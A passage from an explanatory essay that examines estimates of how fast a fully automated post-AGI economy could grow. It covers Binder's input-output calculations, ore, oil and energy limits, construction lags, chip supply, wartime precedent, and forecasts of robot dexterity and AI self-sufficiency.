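By Binder's figures, a tenfold rise in these costs would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, although he writes that it wouldn't affect the growth rate significantly. The rise could be more than tenfold, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain spans four orders of magnitude. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, replacing one worker on $70,000 a year would require about $330,000 of hardware. The definition of AGI limits this objection, because AI that costs much more than a human worker isn't AGI. But high computing needs could still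 delay the point at which Binder's calculation starts to apply.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from about 1% to 17%. Metals would also take a far larger share. Robot manufacturing would take only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, so in this model the growth rate depends mostly on the old heavy industries that supply the rest of the economy.

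The result doesn't seem to depend on using American data. Binder repeats the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming labour costs nothing. The rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures are distorted. The coarser tables give 0.54 for the United States, slightly lower than the detailed ones. China, which has the largest manufacturing industry, isn't among the 18.

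### Ores, oil and electricity

An economy that doubles every year would quickly use up the best deposits of minerals such as copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take roughly that much again. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal.

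*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy twice the present size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the present size. At that size, the worst ore in use would contain about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms may sit scattered inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

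This hardly slows growth before the barrier, because copper mining is such a small part of the economy. Binder puts the combined effect of realistic declines in metal ores at about 0.02 a year. Iron, the metal an industrial build-up needs most, is abundant. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring if the wires are thicker, though motors wound with it are about 30% larger. Some minor metals would be harder to supply. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, makes up such a small share of rare-earth ore that miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times as much other material and discard or store most of it.

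Oil is a more serious limit. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of past consumption went into building today's capital stock. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that the rest of the economy would burn in the meantime. An economy five times the present size would need more oil than is left. These figures are rough because they scale up the whole economy, while the fastest growth path expands only the industries that help to reproduce capital. Natural gas could last until the economy was 8 to 10 times its present size. Coal could last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

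A growing economy would therefore have to electrify within a few doublings. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so replacing fossil fuels would raise total electricity demand only about 1.4-fold. But solar farms, batteries and reactors need more capital than gas plants. At 2023 costs, solar power with four hours of battery storage would cut growth to 0.37 a year, a doubling time of nearly two years. Four hours of storage wouldn't last through a winter night, so an all-solar economy would cost more than this estimate implies. A mixture of solar, wind and nuclear power would avoid some of that cost, though it would need transmission lines that Binder doesn't model.

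Electrification slows growth much more than poorer metal ores do. Even with electrification, the economy still doubles in less time than it takes to build a nuclear power station today.

### The effect of construction lags

A construction lag slows growth because the plants that open today were started by a smaller economy. Suppose that each unit of capital produces k units of new capital a year, after replacing what wears out, and that all output goes into growth. If new capital starts working immediately, the economy grows at rate k. If it starts working only after a lag of T years, the capital added now depends on how much capital existed T years ago:

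dK/dt = k × K(t − T)

If plants take time T to build, an economy growing steadily at rate g was smaller by a factor of exp(gT) when builders started on today's new plants. The growth rate therefore solves g × exp(gT) = k, where k is the growth rate if construction took no time.

If k is 0.8, close to Binder's central estimate, then without a lag g is also 0.8 and the economy doubles in 0.87 years. A six-month lag reduces g to about 0.59, because 0.59 × exp(0.59 × 0.5) is about 0.8, and a two-year lag reduces it to about 0.38. The last column below shows what happens if technology makes capital ten times as productive but the lag stays the same.

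| Lag | Doubling time with k = 0.8 | Doubling time with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 years | About 1 month |
| Six months | 1.2 years | About 3.5 months |
| Two years | 1.8 years | About 8 months |

Construction time limits growth more as technology improves. If capital became ten times as productive, the economy would grow ten times as fast with no construction lag, about four times as fast with a six-month lag, and less than three times as fast with a two-year lag. Cutting the lag from two years to six months would make the economy grow about 1.6 times as fast at today's productivity, and 2.3 times as fast at ten times today's productivity.

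The lag in the equation is shorter than the construction period because it is an average over everything that goes into the factory. If a factory takes two years to build, the first concrete goes in two years before it is useful and the last machines go in just before production starts, so the average lag is about one year. A month of commissioning adds more to the lag than a month of construction, because by then the owner has paid for everything. A chip factory that takes two years to build and another year to reach good yields could have an average lag of nearly two years.

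The simple equation also overstates the effect of slow construction because it delays all capital equally. Buildings and other structures make up only about half of the capital in Binder's model, and equipment usually arrives sooner. When he gives structures a lag of two years and equipment none, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, which means the economy doubles in 17 months. His combined estimate uses average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

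An average lag of six months is reasonable for an economy that builds ordinary factories in about a year. Binder thinks robot crews could build them in three to six months, partly because he treats the 168 working days it took to build Tesla's Shanghai factory as calendar days. This mistake changes the average lag by only about a month. He also leaves out order queues for equipment such as turbines and transformers. That is right for an economy whose suppliers have expanded along with everyone else, but not for today's economy.

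### How much people consume

People will want some of the output for themselves. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double about every 20 months, and that the goods going to people would double just as often. After five years, people would be consuming eight times as much from the automated economy as at the start. Reinvesting half would therefore require less sacrifice from consumers than it seems to, provided that the owners of the machines shared the output.

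Binder's more formal estimate uses a standard model of saving, in which growth equals (r − ρ)/θ. The maximum growth rate is r, and ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the risk that they won't live to see it. θ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and economists' estimates of it mostly fall between 1 and 2. Setting ρ to 0.1 and θ to 1.5 reproduces Binder's results to within rounding. With those values, a maximum rate of 0.59 becomes an actual rate of about 0.32.

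Competition would increase reinvestment. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.8 a year and only one reinvests everything, it will have more than twice the other's production after two years. A government that feared its rival would have a strong reason to build factories instead of houses, much as governments restrict consumption during wars. A savings formula can't predict whether governments would do this for years in peacetime, because that depends on politics, and voters would be able to see what the factories could be making for them instead.

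Binder doesn't combine the pessimistic cases, but a rough way to do so is to add up the extra capital each one requires. Tenfold labour-replacement costs and an all-solar grid would then reduce growth to about 0.32 a year. If there were also a six-month lag on all capital and half the output were consumed, the economy would take about five years to double. That is much slower than the headline figure and would give rivals and the public a good deal more time, but it is still several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

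### Methods designed for cheap labour

Today's factories suit expensive workers and low interest rates, which make it worthwhile to buy long-lasting machines that save labour. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital would be scarce. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if producers changed their methods accordingly, using only technology that exists or once existed. He puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double in roughly four to eight months.

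Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68, which already includes a separate construction lag for each industry, assuming that AI eliminates regulatory delays and that builders match the fastest times anyone has achieved. Removing everything that businesses buy only because they employ people, such as offices, payroll departments and cabs for drivers, raises the rate to 0.88. He is most confident in this change, which alone cuts the doubling time from about 12 months to between 9 and 10.

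Three other changes depend on less certain numbers. One is that AI could manage every plant about as well as the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant, but Binder treats only about a third of the variation between plants as removable by better management and technology.

Owners could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so making a machine last that long would waste money. Factories could also use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage.

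Together, the four changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41, a doubling time of six to six and a half months. Binder is least sure how far equipment costs can fall and how readily industries can replace machinery with labour. His upper estimate for the fall in equipment costs relies on limits that the AI model Claude suggested for each type of equipment, with no measurements to support them. To estimate how readily industries can replace machinery, he extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a wage fall of more than 90%.

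Looking at how people used to make things avoids some of that guesswork. American factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne of steel than they do now, so the maximum self-reproduction rate of the American economy, with labour counted as free, has more than halved since then. Binder lets a computer choose the best method for each of 97 products from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. When he compares only goods that have hardly changed, such as electricity and aluminium, and removes the costs of employing people, the rate is 1.12 per year, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Adding products that are harder to compare, along with better management and cheaper equipment, raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. Some products, such as machine tools, changed between 1987 and 2017, so he compares them by inflation-adjusted value, and he trusts those comparisons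 least.

The seven-to-eight-month figure is therefore better supported than the four-month one. Both leave out consumption, and Binder hasn't recalculated how fast these methods would use up ores and fuel.

### Learning from experience

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar starting point a year before Binder. Using two separate rough calculations, they estimated that robot factories using current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. Binder's much more detailed work makes it less likely that they overlooked a costly industry further up the supply chain. But all three calculations assume that machines can do all the necessary work, so their agreement is not evidence that machines will be able to.

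Davidson and Hadshar also argue that growth would then speed up. They rely on experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, and solar panels and batteries have followed it for decades. If robots become cheaper to make with every doubling, the same amount of industry can produce the next doubling sooner.

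Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The second takes about ten months, the third about eight, and the tenth under two. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take about four and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. Davidson and Hadshar's forecast of doublings in days or weeks depends on doubling times continuing to shorten, with help from AI research.

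Old industries would learn more slowly than this at first. Makers of humanoid robots have produced so few that they could double their cumulative output several times within a year or two. But steelmakers and builders have been producing for far longer, and an industry that has already made 30 times its present annual output would need between four and five years to double its cumulative total, even if its output doubled every year. These older industries dominate the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model, while robot manufacturing is a tiny part of it. Construction, the largest, also has a poor record of learning. Productivity on American building sites has hardly risen in half a century.

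Experience curves also can't easily separate the effect of cumulative production on costs from the effect of research, because in most industries cumulative production and the years spent on research rose together. If research caused most of the cost reductions, producing more robots faster wouldn't by itself bring the same savings. This matters less after a software intelligence explosion, when research labour would be plentiful, though test equipment would still be scarce.

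Cheaper machines don't automatically make plants faster to build. If the construction lag stays at six months, a tenfold gain in productivity brings the doubling time down to about three and a half months, and further gains have less and less effect. The economy could double in weeks only if builders also finished plants in weeks, or made machines so small and simple that they hardly needed plants.

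### What the estimates assume

All these calculations assume full automation, and none of them tests that assumption. Binder's calculation requires machines to take over manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, but people could still do the work in medicine, law and childcare without affecting the growth rate. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require it to understand space and motion. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the 1940s, from handling radioactive material to surgery, which shows that the hardware is good enough when something competent controls it.

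That is good evidence that robots could do most physical work, but weaker evidence that they could do it cheaply. People use remote manipulators where they can't safely or practically be present, and often work more slowly with them than by hand. If the first AI-controlled robots were also slow, the economy would need more of them, bringing it closer to Binder's case with tenfold costs.

A few tasks that only people can do wouldn't stop growth immediately. Binder argues that if machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, the people who had been doing those 19 could move to the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, by which time AI might have learned to do the remaining task. The argument works best if the task is easy to learn. If it requires a rare skill, such as aligning the optics of a chip-printing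 machine, a shortage of workers could appear much earlier.

Industry averages can also hide a bottleneck of this kind. Even with 398 industries, the tables group many different products together and treat each industry's output as able to grow in proportion to investment. ASML plans to increase its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30% a year, far below the growth rate of Binder's economy. Computing is such a small part of that economy that the economy could afford to overspend heavily on chip factories, or could use older chips. But extra money might not be enough for a single company with thousands of specialised suppliers to double its output every year.

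Binder treats the result as conditional on full automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That prediction might be correct, but it is about technology. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". An input-output table can show that there is enough steel and electricity for annual doubling, but not whether governments would permit it, owners would reinvest or a war would destroy the factories.

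The maximum rate also applies only to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. The United States devotes about 1% of its output to machinery, compared with 17% in that mix. The doubling times above exclude the years it would take to shift from one mix to the other.

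## How long would the first doubling take from today's economy?

The American economy makes too few machines to start growing near its maximum rate. It would first have to build factories that make equipment for other factories. Meanwhile, robot owners would still buy most of their steel, power and spare parts from everyone else.

The length of the second window depends more on this slow start than on the top growth rate. Suppose the first doubling of output takes four years and each later one takes a year. The economy would reach 16 times its present size after seven years. The first doubling, when other people's factories still matter most, would take up more than half of that time.

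### A new sector inside the old economy

A simple model gives a first estimate. Investors set up a fully automated sector and reinvest everything it makes. Each year they also put in a share s of the old economy's output, Y, which stays constant. If g is the sector's maximum growth rate, its capital K grows like this:

dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the sector has capital of (sY/g) × (exp(gt) − 1) after t years. Total output has doubled once the new sector makes as much as the old economy. That takes capital worth v × Y, where v is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Solving for t gives the time to double:

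t = ln(1 + vg/s) / g

In the United States, v is about 3. Private investment is about 18% of GDP, but only about 13% of GDP goes into physical things such as buildings and equipment, so 13% is a rough ceiling for s. With g at 0.6, vg is 1.8. Dividing by 0.13 and adding 1 gives 14.8, whose natural logarithm is 2.7. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 4.5 years.

| Share of the old economy's output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
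|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

With g at 0.6, cutting outside investment from 1% of GDP to 0.1% delays the new sector by just under four years. The delay is no longer than that because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, and the largest American technology companies together spent more than that on data centres and other equipment in 2025. A few companies could therefore start the build-up without a national decision to save more.

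Even with the full 13%, the new sector would produce only about 6% as much as the old economy after one year, 17% after two and 36% after three.

The formula is probably too optimistic about the 13%. Much of that money now goes to replacing worn-out equipment and building houses, so diverting all of it would shrink the old economy. The formula also omits any delay in buying machines. If investors tried to spend $4 trillion a year on robot factories, the world's toolmakers couldn't fill the orders.

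### Seventy-one industries

Binder deals with the shortage of machines by modelling 71 American industries separately. The 398 industries used for the maximum growth rate would take too long to compute. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how hard to run each industry's plants and where to put new equipment. No industry can produce more than its plants allow. The planner can invest only what is left after industries have taken their materials, replaced what wore out and supplied consumers. People keep consuming as much of every good as they do now, and foreign trade stays the same.

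Over a long enough period, a planner who wants more of almost any product, whether electricity or shoes, can get it fastest by moving first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, letting that mix grow, and switching to the final product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by going out of the way to reach a fast road.

Industries grow at very different speeds on this path. Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because it is tiny today compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes longer. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and new power stations need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

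| Case, with no construction lag | Energy output doubles | Reaches 4 times | Reaches 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, present operating hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at the expected cost, present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same costs, plants running around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling time depends heavily on operating hours but little on the cost of robots. If plants run around the clock, the number of robots in the model grows from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early growth is roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, though the model leaves out the time needed to open the first robot factories.

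Construction lags and consumption slow the start. The lags in Binder's growth estimate average 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital. The next table assumes plants run around the clock. Each cell gives the years until energy output doubles, then the further years until it doubles again.

| Largest share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.4, then 1.5 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.7, then 2.2 |
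| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first doubling of energy would take about four years, or four to five in the cases Binder finds most plausible. The second would take roughly half as long, at least when investment is high. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

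Investing half of output would be a huge change for the United States but a smaller one for China, which already invests about 40%. Consumers wouldn't have to become poorer in absolute terms, since consumption of every good in the model stays at or above its present level. They would have to wait for improvements, though, because several industries now send everything they have left over to consumers, and the planner can't expand those industries while also raising consumption of all goods from the first day.

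The model starts with mature robots and investors who already know what to build, which makes the first doubling too quick. But it also starts from an economy that hasn't prepared at all, which could make the doubling too slow, since companies may have spent years building robot factories and power stations by the time AGI arrives.

The planner's perfect foresight is harder to justify. Real investors would bid against each other for the same machine tools and building crews, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. High prices would bring idle factories back into use, but some investment would go to projects that couldn't get parts. Four to five years seems too precise an estimate given this competition, and the lower half of the table is at least as believable as the upper half.

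### Converting what already exists

Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in houses, shops, offices and hospitals that a fast-growing economy would have little use for. Binder tests whether turning some of this into factories would speed up growth, by letting the planner take apart any industry's capital and recover a fraction of its value as building work, machinery or electronics. Even with an unrealistically high fraction, energy output doubles only a few months sooner.

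Most existing capital already produces things people need, so the planner can't divert it without lowering living standards. Houses are the largest mismatch between today's capital and the mix that fast growth requires, but people live in them, and even empty houses would be poorly suited to industrial production. Postponing purchases of cars and refrigerators frees little capital, since durable goods make up less than 2% of consumption in the model.

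Davidson and Hadshar are more hopeful about conversion. In their note for Forethought, they expect manufacturers to redirect existing plants to robots at first, and to need new factories only after robot technology has improved. Ford's conversion at Louisville suggests that a car plant could become a robot plant within a year, so the first million robots would arrive sooner. This is compatible with Binder's result, because energy limits the doubling and existing buildings such as shopping centres can't be converted into power stations.

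### Are leading-edge chips the real limit?

Robots need computing power as well as electricity, and chip factories are among the slowest things to build. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling physical capital. The commenter still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but wanted to see this bottleneck analysed.

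Binder, who posts there as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold back the rest, even if they cost much more than expected. An economy can also make up for long lead times by starting more plants. A Forethought author makes the same argument about mines. If a mine takes three years to open and the number of robots doubles every year, builders can start enough mines to multiply their number by eight every three years.

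The reader wasn't persuaded that extra spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought the shortage might appear around the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder admitted he hadn't looked at chips in detail, and that the industry averages could hide a bottleneck. Another reader asked whether the problem affected only chips that need EUV machines, since older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in quantity.

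People who know chipmaking tend to expect slower growth. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, whose author spent more than three years putting AI into chip factories, predicts that AGI would raise the growth of advanced chip output from 14% a year to between 17% and 18%. Output would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The main limits are the supply of EUV machines and the physical testing needed to improve yields. The author calls the growth figure a guess, and the argument covers only AI without capable robots.

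Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, attribute the limit on chip production to a shortage of skilled people, though they still consider a large expansion plausible over the next decade. If they are right about the cause, AGI would relieve much of the shortage, because it could do the engineers' work immediately and the technicians' work once good robots were available.

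A rough calculation can indicate when chips would start to matter. By Binder's figures, a server with eight leading AI chips can run about 30 robots around the clock, so the 20 million robots in the fourth year would need a little over five million chips. Nvidia alone sold several million data-centre chips in 2025.

By the eighth year, 300 million robots would need about 80 million chips. If the world made five million chips in the first year and increased production by 30% a year, in line with ASML's plans, it would have made about 120 million by then. That would be enough for the robots but leave few for research, management and AI's other work. These numbers fit well with the reader's guess that the shortage would come after several doublings.

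Binder's case is much weaker if robots need more computing power than he assumes. If each robot needed 100 times as much, the first 20 million robots would require over 500 million chips, and chip supply would limit even the first doubling. A software intelligence explosion makes such a high requirement less likely, because the AI would already have been finding ways to do the same work with less computing.

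### People directed by AI

Until there are many robots, AI would direct human workers, for example by telling someone who had never repaired a pump which bolt to loosen. Davidson and Hadshar estimate very roughly that this could raise physical output tenfold.

Making each worker more productive contributes about a factor of two to the tenfold increase, and running firms better contributes a factor of three. A larger physical workforce has to contribute the remaining factor of about 1.7. Many people who lose desk jobs to AI would be looking for work, and the boom would raise demand for builders and machinists.

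The twofold gain per worker is near the high end of what studies of manual jobs have found. In the studies Forethought cites, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. If ability follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Instructions can prevent mistakes and wasted trips, but they can't remove physical limits such as fatigue and unsteady hands.

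David Manheim objects that the estimate may be too low, since the best workers are often many times better than average. Davidson and Hadshar cite one study that supports him, in which workers three standard deviations above average are worth 25 times as much as the median worker. Differences this large are more plausible in jobs where a good idea can be worth millions than in bricklaying, where everyone has to do the same physical work.

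The threefold gain from better management looks too high for existing plants. Davidson and Hadshar base it on firms two standard deviations above average, which produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much from the same inputs. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats only about a third of the gap between average and top plants as removable, because the rest comes from things like location, pricing and errors in the data. Closing that third would raise the average factory's output by only about 12%. AI might manage a factory better than any human has, so the gain could exceed 12%, but a threefold gain would need far more than good management as we know it.

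The workforce could grow by much more than 1.7-fold in the industries that matter, because manufacturing, construction and mining employ only about one in seven American workers. Extra workers are most useful where machines are idle at night, as in many machine shops. They add little to a steelworks or power station that already runs around the clock.

If AI made workers 1.3 times as productive and improved firms by 12%, and the workforce grew 1.7-fold, output would rise about 2.5-fold. That assumes each extra worker has tools, materials and power, and power would run short first. AI also needs time to learn what the people in each plant know. A commenter on the Forethought note gives the example of a machine that works only if someone first tightens a particular screw, a step no manual mentions.

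Even a twofold gain would still matter for the second window. Many factories could double their output with hardly any robots, perhaps within a year or two, and much of the extra output could go into building the automated sector. During this period, the people in charge would depend on the cooperation of millions of workers.

### The American war economy

The closest historical test is the Second World War, when the United States, already a rich country, tried to change what it made as fast as it could. The table gives rounded figures. The ships in it are merchant ships, measured by the weight they could carry.

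| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million tons) | Electricity from utilities (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 142 |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 1.1 | 165 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 8.1 | 186 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 19.2 | 218 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 16.3 | 228 |

Over four years of wartime, aircraft production rose 16-fold and electricity production only 1.6-fold. In Binder's model, small industries also multiply quickly while energy lags. At the wartime rate, electricity production would have taken nearly six years to double, which is close to his result for a one-year construction lag.

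The order of events in American rearmament also fits the turnpike theorem. American toolmakers shipped about $200 million of machine tools in 1939 and $1.3 billion in 1942. Their output then fell because the arms factories had most of the tools they needed, while aircraft production kept rising for two more years. But even in the rush of 1940 and 1941, machine-tool output took about a year to double. The planner in Binder's model doubles machinery within months, so the model's first year is probably too fast.

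New plants took a long time to reach full speed. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941 and finished its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942, but the plant didn't approach one bomber an hour until 1944. Although Ford knew mass production as well as any company in the world, it still had to train tens of thousands of workers and keep changing its tooling as the air force changed the design. AI could shorten the training and some of the redesign.

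The US economy as a whole grew by about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944. It started with more slack than today's economy has, since about one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940 and many factories had spare capacity after the Depression. On the other hand, the government spent about 40% of output on the war at its peak, and weapons don't add to productive capacity. An automated economy that put the same share into machines would gain some further growth from them, and it wouldn't run out of workers. Judging by the war, a first doubling in about four to six years seems reasonable, and one in two years seems very hard.

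But weapons could multiply long before the economy doubled. The United States made eight times as many military aircraft in 1942 as in 1940, while its electricity output grew by less than a third. A country that used its first automated factories to build drones instead of more factories could pull ahead of its rivals in arms within two or three years. It would give up some later growth, and rivals with factories of their own could build drones too.

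## Could the build-up take decades, or only months?

The estimate of a first doubling in four to six years assumes that robots can do almost all industrial work when the build-up starts, and that they build factories much like today's. The build-up could take decades if robots break down too often or can't do certain jobs, or only months if superintelligence invents machines that copy themselves within days.

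### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

AI would be self-sufficient if it and its machines could maintain and expand themselves after every human had died. Robots would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make new chips and cope with surprises such as geomagnetic storms. In early 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than AGI. She thinks it might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

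The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects the build-up to take far longer. He and Cotra debated their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

A software intelligence explosion wouldn't settle the dispute between Lee and Cotra over how long the build-up would take. According to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough capable bodies. Once a prototype has all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired copies. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots aren't very useful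 mainly because their control software is poor, so better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. She also expects AI companies and their suppliers to put new abilities to work within a couple of years, because they are eager to automate and face little regulation.

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra suggests tracking how many people AI still needs before then. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. Later they might depend on people without special training who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society that way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand would be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots.

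For the second window, this number matters more than the date of full self-sufficiency. Ten million workers could stop the machines by staying at home, but if AI needed only a few hundred people, whoever controlled the AI could pay or force them to keep working.

### Robots that wear out

Lee's doubts come partly from watching a much simpler robot. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship was delivering lunches in wheeled boxes that travelled at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects that the profit on each delivery is small, that the robots need people to maintain them, and that making them more reliable takes a lot of engineering.

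A humanoid has many more parts that can fail. Lee imagines one whose elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, work out when a population of robots could sustain itself despite such losses. In its simplest form, their condition compares r, the number of new robots that each working robot helps to make in a year, with δ, the rate at which robots wear out. The population grows by its own efforts only if r/δ is greater than 1. Each robot therefore has to contribute more than one new robot, on average, before it wears out, whether that takes five years or a week.

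The same model projects about 4 billion humanoids in 2100 if only human-run industry makes them, while the UN projects about 10 billion people. Zaccone and colleagues fit the model to a Morgan Stanley forecast of a billion humanoids by 2050, so its projection isn't independent evidence of slow growth. If robots start building robots in 2050 and add an extra 4% a year, there are as many humanoids as people by around 2090.

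Frequent breakdowns matter much less if repairs are quick and cheap. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so a weekly breakdown hardly matters if another robot can fit a new $500 motor in an hour. But if each repair takes a month at the factory, the robot spends most of its time there. Car makers run industrial arms for years, so engineers can make durable joints, but those arms are bolted to the floor and plugged into the wall, while a humanoid has to carry its own battery and keep its limbs light.

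### Hands and touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the company behind the Roomba, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids won't become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars that investors are spending to train them. He thinks they lack an essential sense, touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). A robot trained on videos of people at work can see how their hands move but not what they feel, such as a screw starting to slip. Brooks expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but he thinks they will look like neither today's robots nor people.

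Most jobs may not need such a good hand. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. People with numbed fingertips can still pick up a full glass without spilling it, though they grip too hard and fumble quick movements. Robots also don't have to hold tools, because an engineer can fix a welding torch or screwdriver directly to the arm.

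Robots with simple grippers are improving quickly too. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of tasks, called the Humanoid Olympic Games, that he thought no robot could yet do. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set harder tasks, which robots had not completed when Binder reviewed the field in 2026.

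The comparison with amputees is a little too favourable to robots, since many amputees have one good hand and can choose work that suits them. Binder concedes that robots will struggle longest with work done by feel, such as fastening a connector hidden behind a pipe. Robots also have trouble with floppy objects, and people still assemble most wiring harnesses by hand. He guesses that a few percent of tasks would be impossible to automate with today's hardware.

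Lee accepts part of this reply. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, even if someone had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. That makes durability a more serious obstacle than touch, since a clumsy robot can still do useful work as long as it doesn't break.

### How much industrial work needs a body?

Binder has tried to measure how much of the necessary work is physical. He starts from the occupations that the fastest-growing economy would need, mostly in heavy industry, and splits each into tasks using O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. He then weights each task by the number of workers who do it.

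| Kind of task | Share of labour | How a machine could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, planning, coordination, and tasks that robots make unnecessary | A little over half | AI on a computer, or nobody |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Moving and handling things | 33% | Robot bodies |

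Factory jobs account for half of the manual work. Engineers can design a factory so that parts always arrive in the same place, which makes this the easiest part to automate. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction and mining, where the ground and the weather vary. The remaining 18% is maintenance, repair and installation, or about 6% of all the labour in the table.

Repair is difficult to automate because every breakdown is different and the broken part may be in a cramped space. Binder proposes doing less of it on the spot. Data centres and airlines already replace a failed module with a working one and mend the old one on a bench, where a robot could work more easily. New factories could also have cables and bolts within a robot's reach.

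That would help least during the first doubling, when nearly all the power stations, mines and steelworks would have been designed for human hands. The percentages also measure hours of work, not how much depends on them. A repair that takes one hour a month can stop a whole production line, and a heading such as "repairing machinery" covers both changing a filter and realigning a turbine. Binder hasn't checked each construction task to see whether machines can do it. His breakdown is good evidence that robots could take over most of the work, but not that the rest is unimportant.

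### Knowledge that nobody has written down

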